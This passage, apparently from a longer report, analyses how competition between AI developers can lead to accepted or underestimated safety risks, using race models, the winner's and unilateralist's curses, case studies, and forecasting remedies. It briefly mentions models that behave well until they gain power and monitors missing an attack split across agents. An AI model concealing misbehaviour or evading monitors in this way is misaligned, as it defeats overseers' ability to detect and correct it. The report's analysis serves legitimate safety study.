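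## How can competition make safety problems look easier?

Competition can make a safety problem seem easier than it is, or leave the decision to whoever thinks the problem is easiest. But someone who fears a rival more than an accident, as Bessent did when he rejected a pause, may accept a great danger without underestimating it.

Suppose a safety team knows a rival is about to launch, so it interprets some ambiguous test results favorably and reports a 2% risk of serious damage when the risk is really 20%. A better forecast might stop the release. But a company that already knows the risk is 20% needs some assurance that its rival will wait too if it is to delay its own release.

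### Taking a risk that everyone understands

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which every team knows how dangerous its own choices are. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

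A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have a high e without feeling any hostility toward its rivals.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

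s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If the two teams could agree on complete safety, each would have a 50% chance of success instead of 25%, but a team that chose complete safety alone would lower its own chance.

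The risk increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams are competing with e = 1, and both know that the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the rival 0.7. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win by choosing just under 0.5. That would give the rival almost a 50% chance of success, compared with nothing if it lost. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.1, so that the rival could catch up only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know the race was so close would have had no reason to cut safety that much.

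The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the chance of disaster in four races.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

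A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skimping on precautions. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

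In 2013, developers were close to the case where no team knows any team's capability, because no one could tell how hard it would be to build such an AI. Today they can see a rival's test scores on the day it releases a new system. However, the race model only covers information about capability. If teams could also check each other's precautions, each would have less reason to fear that the other was neglecting safety.

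These results follow from assumptions, such as a single winner and no regulator, so they aren't evidence of how companies behave. But since every team in the model knows its own s exactly, they do show that a race can end in disaster even when no team misjudges the risk.

### A race between 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. It had 338 participants, recruited online, compete in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units.

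Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. A player who always chose unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose unsafe half the time faced half that risk. With a 60% maximum, two players who always chose safe would average 59 units each. If one player always chose unsafe, the other would average 5 units by always choosing safe and 27 by always choosing unsafe, even after accounting for the risk.

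Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% maximum did not choose unsafe significantly less often than players facing 60%, and players' attitude to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

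Players also tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they were behind. The evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title, because the effect of a lead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn that they don't prove cause and effect.

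The players could see their accumulated risk as they played, so the experiment is evidence that people take known risks in response to a rival, but not that a rival changes what they believe about the risk. Every player had an opponent, so the experiment also can't show how much more careful people would be without one. And the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt people who had no part in the race.

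### When the most optimistic developer acts

The winner's curse helps projects with underestimated costs win approval, and it can also make the most optimistic developer the one that acts. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described the effect in 1971. Oil companies bid for the right to drill without knowing how much oil they will find. Even if their experts' estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. According to a book extract in Fortune, the engineers had noticed that the sites they won usually disappointed them.

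*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Winning bidders were too optimistic even though the students were too pessimistic on average. Similarly, AI researchers could overestimate the difficulty of a safety problem on average, while the developer that goes ahead underestimates it.

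Suppose a safety problem needs another ten years of work, and five developers independently estimate how long it will take. Their estimates are normally distributed and right on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between 7 and 13 years. The lowest of five such estimates averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 6.5 years (10 − 1.16 × 3). If the developer with that estimate schedules a dangerous system for the date when it expects a solution, the system will arrive about three and a half years too early.

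Real developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they will make some of the same errors. If half the variance is shared, the independent part has a standard deviation of about 2.1 years, and the lowest estimate averages about 7.5 years. The table shows how the lowest estimate falls as the number of developers grows.

| Number of developers | Average lowest estimate, independent errors | Average lowest estimate, half the variance shared |
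|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 2 | 8.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 5 | 6.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 5.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 20 | 4.4 years | 6.0 years |

Shared errors reduce the winner's curse, but they can make all the developers too optimistic at once, or equally, too pessimistic.

Competition in this example affects whose estimate people act on, without changing any developer's own estimate. The calculation therefore matters only if optimism helps determine who goes first. It might, since someone who thinks a problem will take 30 years is unlikely to found a company that needs it solved in five. But the developer with the most money or computing power may go first instead, and it could be one of the more cautious ones. Nobody has published the private estimates that would settle this.

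The oil industry's record is mixed. Of 1,223 drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1969, 62% produced no oil or gas and only 22% were profitable. A second analysis, with different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that the companies would have made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had bid less.

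Fully rational bidders would avoid the curse by lowering their bids, but Thaler cites evidence that people find this hard to learn. In one experiment, 69 business students played a company takeover game with a similar trap 20 times and saw their profit or loss after each attempt. Only five learned to avoid the trap. Construction managers, who bid for contracts all the time, did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but not elsewhere. AI developers have had much less practice with releases that could end in disaster than those managers had with bidding.

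### One lab is enough

A similar problem arises when nobody is competing for profit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can act alone. For example, five labs might each decide whether to publish a powerful model that anyone can download and modify. Suppose publication would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each lab's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that publication would do good, but the chance that at least one of the five believes this and publishes the model is 58%.

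A lab can correct for this without talking to the others. It can ask what it would conclude if it were the only lab in favour, since its decision matters most in that case. In one version of the model, a lab should act only if it estimates a benefit above 0.54 when there are two labs, and above 1 when there are four.

The curse also applies when one participant can block something that needs everybody's agreement. If five labs have to agree on a slowdown, it can fail because one of them mistakenly thinks safety is under control.

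Acting alone is not always a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer to the group. A lab that published a warning against its competitors' wishes would also be acting alone.

### Reading the evidence from one side

Competition can also change what a person sincerely believes. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one would like to be true. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) measured how far two people's beliefs can diverge for this reason when they read the same evidence.

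In one experiment, 98 business students received a legal case in which a plaintiff was suing for $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Half played the plaintiff and half the defendant. Everyone read the same 27 pages and predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for getting close. The students then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without one. If they failed, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560.

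In the pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 65% of the pairs settled. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, and 96% of the pairs settled.

The students in the first group had good reason to be accurate, since they could earn a reward for a close prediction and avoid fees by settling, but they still judged the case in their own side's favor. In earlier experiments, telling participants about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased and thought that they were immune. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, and reports evidence of it from real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

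These experiments support the idea that competition can shift people's beliefs. But they involved opponents arguing over a sum of money, so we can't use the $21,783 to predict how far an AI developer would misjudge a safety test. A better experiment would be to give the same ambiguous safety results to two groups of engineers and tell only one group that a competitor was about to launch. If that group rated the model as safer, it would be strong evidence that competition affects how engineers judge safety.

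*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the argument that alignment research depends on having more capable models, both to study and to help with the research. If that is true, slowing down would also slow alignment research, and developers would lose little safety by racing. The argument may be right, and Leike's plan to automate alignment research depends partly on it. But it is also convenient for AI companies, because it lets them regard the work they most want to do as a contribution to safety. They should therefore be especially careful to look for evidence against it.

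### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul plane with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new design. In 2011 American Airlines, one of Boeing's most loyal customers, prepared to order hundreds of planes from Airbus, and Boeing decided it could respond faster by putting larger engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967.

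The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. Regulators accepted this kind of assumption as standard. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption. Boeing also had a financial reason to say the plane would need little new training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots had to train in a simulator.

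The case shows both effects of competition. If the engineers sincerely thought the slow response was unrepresentative, they underestimated the problem while working to a schedule that left little room for a redesign, which would be motivated reasoning. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about MCAS, which is closer to strategic misrepresentation. A jury acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It accepted a known risk by letting the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

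It is hard to say how much of this was due to competitive pressure from Airbus. Organizations without a close competitor also hide faults and miss warnings, as NASA did with the space shuttle. Airbus faced the same pressure and sold thousands of A320neos without a comparable disaster.

### Fear of a rival

In the late 1950s, some US intelligence estimates suggested that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles within a few years, many more than the United States would have. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, American spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

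Analysts had little solid evidence before the satellites, so self-interest could easily affect their judgment. The US Air Force, which would have received much of the money for new missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did, though its officers may have believed those estimates.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar error about a rival. He realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues note that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

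In both cases, people misjudged their opponent rather than the difficulty of making a weapon safe. But a developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it may take a safety risk that it fully understands and would otherwise refuse. In the race model, the leader cuts its precautions when its lead looks small, whether or not it is.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could make governments and companies feel insecure, discourage them from cooperating, and tempt them to cut corners on safety. A race could then start because people expected one.

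Such talk has since become common. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every intellectual task. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI had begun, and argued that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

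The fear also exists in China. *Hindustan Times' Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a widely shared post on the platform WeChat, supposedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek. The post compared Anthropic building a superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In the race model, someone with that opinion would have an enmity of at least 1. One engineer doesn't speak for a company, but the post's popularity suggests that others share the fear.

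### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its next models, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

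The new rule resembles the race model's prediction that a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead. The rule makes a pause depend on the position of rivals as well as on the danger, which is evidence that competition led Anthropic to accept more risk. It does not show that Anthropic had come to think safety was easier, because in that case the company could have kept the promise and expected never to have to act on it.

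A careful developer can have an unselfish reason not to pause alone. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of building the first superintelligence, and the risk of disaster is 10% if Anthropic builds it and 20% if a rival does. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 16%. If Anthropic drops out, a rival builds it first and the risk rises to 20%.

This argument assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't affect how the other developers behave. If competing with Anthropic makes everyone hurry, and this raises every developer's risk by half, the overall risk with Anthropic in the race is 24%, and the world would be safer if it dropped out. If the increase is only a quarter, the overall risk is the same with or without Anthropic. Nobody can measure the increase reliably, and any developer that wants to stay in the race has a reason to believe it is small. So even a developer that knowingly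 accepts a risk can be relying on a belief that competition has distorted.

### Rivals who ask to slow down

Leading AI companies warned about safety in 2026, which suggests that competition does not make every developer think it is easy. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American developers. Elon Musk endorsed it, and Sam Altman promised to follow Amodei's suggestion of letting independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. In November, Axios reported that some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models.

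The Hindustan Times noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk rarely agree on anything, given their lawsuits and public insults. Their agreement here shows that competitors can admit difficulty in public. It fits better with a race in which developers know the risk and are afraid to stop alone than with one in which competition keeps them from seeing it.

Critics had other explanations. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked why a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set the safety rules for everyone. David Sacks pointed out that companies that want to slow down can simply do so, and suspected them of asking the government to protect them from competition. Amodei replied that the companies needed at least an exemption from competition law, because a court might treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion.

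Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from slowing down on its own, and OpenAI had just done so briefly. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not want to do it alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

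Beliefs about how hard safety is can change this calculation. Suppose both sides come to believe that if either side races, it will probably cause a disaster that hurts both. Racing alone might then be worth only 2 points instead of 4, and racing together only 1. Each side should still race if it expects the other to, because 1 is better than 0. But if it trusts the other to hold back, it should hold back too, because 3 is better than 2. The problem is now a lack of trust, which inspections and agreements can help with. Two governments that underestimate the difficulty of alignment may therefore think they have to keep racing, when a more accurate estimate would give both a reason to stop.

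President Trump was not persuaded. He said that only China would gain from a slowdown and that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president.

A call to slow down can also rest on an optimistic view of the problem. Amodei treated the summer's hacking incidents largely as avoidable errors. In one, a contractor left Anthropic's models connected to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. He thought a slower pace would leave more resources for careful operations, and cited commercial aviation as a competitive industry that had learned to be safe. More time will help a great deal if such failures come mainly from careless work under time pressure. But careful operations won't be enough if, as Robinson and Hubinger have said, nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

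### When customers reward safety

Amodei's comparison with aviation is also the best argument that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is one of the safest ways to travel, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and crashes are expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than designing MCAS properly would have cost. AI companies have similar reasons to be careful. If a company's agent deletes customers' files, those customers can switch to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise their models as their most aligned yet, which they would be unlikely to do if customers didn't care.

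Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces work fairly well for small risks and for accidents that harm a company's own customers, but not for catastrophes. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and could reduce that chance to 1% by spending $20 billion. The spending would prevent $50 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so the spending would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend the money. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

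Customers also can't reward safety they don't observe. They will notice an agent that deletes files, but not a model that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise. Strong competition on safety could therefore produce models that please customers and score well on tests without solving the problems that worry Hubinger. Years of satisfied customers might even make companies more confident that their models are safe.

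Developers also share a reputation, which gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Trout compares a major AI accident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which damaged the whole American nuclear industry. Within nine months, American electricity companies had set up a joint institute to inspect each other's reactors. But most of them had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping each other, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping a direct competitor.

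## Which forecasting methods reduce optimism, and by how much?

Knowing about a bias does little to remove it, as the students in the mock lawsuits showed. Psychologists have had more success with procedures that change which evidence forecasters consider, or that hold them accountable for their accuracy. Some work well, but almost none of the trials involved AI safety.

### Reference class forecasting

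The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to start the forecast from how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps. Planners first choose a class of past projects large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. They then find the distribution of outcomes in that class. Finally, they place the new project in the distribution and treat it as better or worse than its predecessors only if they have evidence that it is.

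For example, half of the 172 road projects in Flyvbjerg's reference class exceeded their estimates by at most about 15%, and 80% by at most 32%. A planner who estimates that a road will cost £100 million should therefore budget £115 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £132 million for an 80% chance. A town building its only bypass needs the higher figure, but a government that pays for hundreds of roads can use the lower one, because savings on some will offset overruns on others.

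*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out a longer, five-step version of the method, which adjusts the planners' intuitive estimate towards the average for comparable projects. Suppose those projects took 30 months on average and a team thinks it will need 12. If such estimates correlate at 0.5 with actual times, the team should move its estimate halfway to the average and forecast 21 months. If the estimates have no predictive value, it should forecast 30.

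The British Treasury has told government departments since 2003 to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The first recorded use of the corrections for transport projects was in October 2004, when consultants reviewed a plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected the line to cost about £320 million, including £64 million for risk and optimism. The consultants added 57% to the base cost of £255 million, based on past rail projects, and estimated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough.

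Nobody can compare that forecast with the outcome, because the city later merged parts of its planned lines into one. The city opened a shortened version of that line in 2014 for £776 million, against a budget of £545 million. Crossrail, a railway under London, was the most expensive project forecast with the method as of *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), which gave its cost as £16 billion. It opened in 2022, more than three years late, and cost nearly £19 billion.

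### Did British budgets become more accurate?

Two projects are too few to show whether a method works on average. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. They went over budget by an average of 5%, compared with 38% before the reform.

This comparison probably overstates the effect. The 38% comes from an earlier study of 50 large public projects of several kinds, and Park could not re-measure them because the government no longer held the records. Park also left out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete.

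A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Park examined 68 American transport projects from the same years, whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead of a reference class. Their budgets were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. The British budgets were meant to be sufficient 50% of the time, and 62% of those projects stayed within them. The two countries differ in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that using a reference class removes much of the average error.

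The method is much less useful for any single project. A planner can use it to estimate how far similar projects tend to go over budget, but not to predict whether hers will go over by far more. The British results still had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and one project cost 176% more than its budget.

Park's results also bear on whether the method works when planners mislead people on purpose. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential there, because a city that corrects its own forecast loses funding to cities that don't. Kahneman told Park that it should still work if an independent body does the checking, because past outcomes are the same whatever the planner's motives. Kahneman may be right, as Park concludes, but Park had no evidence of what the British planners privately believed, so some of the improvement may have come from correcting honest mistakes.

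### Choosing a class for an AI safety goal

A reference class forecast depends on which projects are in the class. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) replaced the original British data with a much larger dataset. The table shows how far costs exceeded estimates in each dataset.

| Type of project | Number of projects, 2004 and 2020 | Median overrun, 2004 and 2020 | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within, 2004 and 2020 |
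|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 and 977 | 15% and 16% | 32% and 47% |
| Rail | 46 and 355 | 40% and 19% | 57% and 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 and 117 | 23% and 20% | 55% and 62% |

A planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget would have added 40% to the estimated cost of a railway in 2004 but only 19% in 2020, mostly because the later figure was based on more railways. If the median of 46 projects can be this misleading, the median of five or ten AI safety projects could easily be worse. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that offers this kind of forecasting, considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful conclusions.

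Suppose an AI developer is 90% sure that by 31 December 2027 it will have a new safeguard that outside specialists can't defeat. Several of the reference classes already described could apply to this forecast, as could two sets of IT projects from the 2020 data.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,318 IT projects worldwide | Finished on time | About 50% |
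| 36 British IT projects | Finished on time | About 20% |
| 37 honours theses | Finished by the date the student thought most likely | 30% |
| 9 defences accepted by a conference in 2018 | Survived re-testing | 22% |
| 44 defences in four re-testing studies | Survived re-testing | 5% |

The first three classes cover whether a safeguard arrives on time, and the last two cover whether it works, because those defences already existed when researchers attacked them. If the two are independent, the developer should multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance that a safeguard arrives on time and works. The most favourable pair gives 0.5 × 0.22, or 11%, and the least favourable gives 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

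Neither figure is very reliable. The specialists who re-tested those defences may have picked ones they expected to break, and few of the IT projects involved AI. But every row of the table is far below 90%, so the choice of class affects the size of the correction much more than its direction.

The developer may have good reasons for expecting to do better. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased estimate from inside a project should either match the record of similar projects or come with clear evidence of why this one is different. Suppose the safeguard is ready on time, so only the 22% applies, and a first team of specialists spends 200 hours attacking it without success. If a sound safeguard would always survive such an attack and a flawed one would survive 40% of the time, the chance that it is sound nearly doubles, from 22% to 41%, but is still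 less than half of what the developer claimed.

A goal such as aligning a superintelligence is harder to assign to a reference class. The Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project are possible comparisons, but people remember them partly because they met their main goals. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technology. He thinks the method helps most when a project is new to the people doing it but uses technology that others know well. An AI company building its first large monitoring system is in that position, but a company trying to control a superintelligence would be using technology that nobody knows well.

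### Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

Forecasters also need a record of their forecasts and a way to score it that doesn't reward exaggeration. They can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

Suppose AI companies meet 30% of their dated safety goals. A company that always forecasts 90% scores 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails, for an average of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 0.57. A company that always forecasts 30% scores 0.49 when it succeeds and 0.09 when it fails, for an average of 0.21. More generally, if goals succeed with probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

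p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from uncertainty about whether the goals will be met, and a forecaster who gives every goal the same forecast can't avoid it. The second part penalizes her for being wrong about the success rate. It is zero only when f equals p, so she gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

Some scoring rules that look reasonable aren't proper. If a company's score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, an honest forecast of 30% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 0% would receive only 0.30, so forecasters would learn to claim certainty they don't have.

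The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Forecasting 90% when the true rate is 30% adds 0.36 to the score, as does forecasting 30% when the true rate is 90%. Detecting optimism therefore requires the average signed error as well, which is +0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. A good score is also a weak incentive for a company that raises money by announcing 90%, since investors may pay it far more for the announcement than it loses by being wrong.

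### Training and teams

The largest trials of forecasting training took place in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research groups competed to forecast world events, such as elections, conflicts and economic crises. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited more than 2,000 volunteers in the first year and randomly assigned them to training in probability, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, see the crowd's forecasts, or discuss the questions in teams.

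The training in probability took less than an hour and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that versions of the training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of the four years, compared with no training. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, puts the advantage of teams over individuals higher, at 23% in the first year. For the second year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did better again, partly because the researchers had picked talented people.

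These are impressive results for measures that take so little effort, and random assignment makes them much stronger evidence than Park's comparisons. But improvements of this size would still leave a very optimistic forecaster far too optimistic. The company that always says 90% succeeds at only 30% of its goals. If it improved its score of 0.57 by 10% solely by lowering its forecast, it would now say 85%. An improvement of 23% would bring the forecast down to 78%.

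The comparison is rough, since volunteers in the tournament also improved in other ways, such as telling likely events from unlikely ones. They had little personal stake in whether a foreign government fell, while an engineer forecasting her own project has more reason to hope it succeeds. The training might help her either more or less than it helped them.

### Premortems

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the leader asks the team to imagine that its plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. People who would otherwise hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do so because the leader has asked them to.

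Klein supported the idea with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, the study found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Management articles have repeated the figure since.

*Back to the Future* doesn't support the claim of a 30% improvement. Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether the reasons were correct or whether anybody's forecasts improved, so the 30% is at most an increase in the number of reasons people gave.

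Still, the result gives some support to Klein's instructions. A leader who says "this has failed" should get a longer and more concrete list of reasons than one who asks what might go wrong. For an AI monitor, a reason such as "it missed an attack because the model split the work among five agents" is more useful than "coverage may be incomplete".

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 people who were judging a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate, or whether a premortem would lower confidence in good plans just as much as in bad ones.

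Imagining failures may not change people's forecasts of when they will finish a task. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had people describe pessimistic scenarios for a task before predicting its completion time. Participants found these scenarios implausible, so their predictions stayed as optimistic as before. A premortem may therefore be better for finding faults in a plan than for predicting when it will be finished.

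### Considering the opposite

A simpler exercise is to ask what would count against one's own judgment. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Students given no further instructions found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and their views grew stronger. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told students to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

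Someone reading the results of a safety test can ask the same question. Developers may accept the result when their model passes a test in an artificial scenario, but object that the scenario was unrealistic when it fails. If they would have raised that objection after a failure, they should also raise it after a pass.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found a similar effect on confidence. Their participants answered general knowledge questions and stated how sure they were of each answer. Writing down reasons against the chosen answer made their confidence more realistic. Writing down reasons in favour had no effect, presumably because participants had already thought of those. Listing the weaknesses of their own case similarly helped the students in the mock lawsuits.

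Asking people to think of too many alternatives can increase their bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people how else a past event could have turned out. Those who had to think of ten alternatives found it hard, took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable, and ended up more biased than before. Asking for two worked better. An AI company that requires engineers to list twenty ways their safeguard could fail may make them more confident in it.

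### When opponents choose the questions

All these methods assume that a forecaster wants to correct her own view. In an adversarial collaboration, people try to correct each other's views. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

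The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants because they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and by video, and wrote forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

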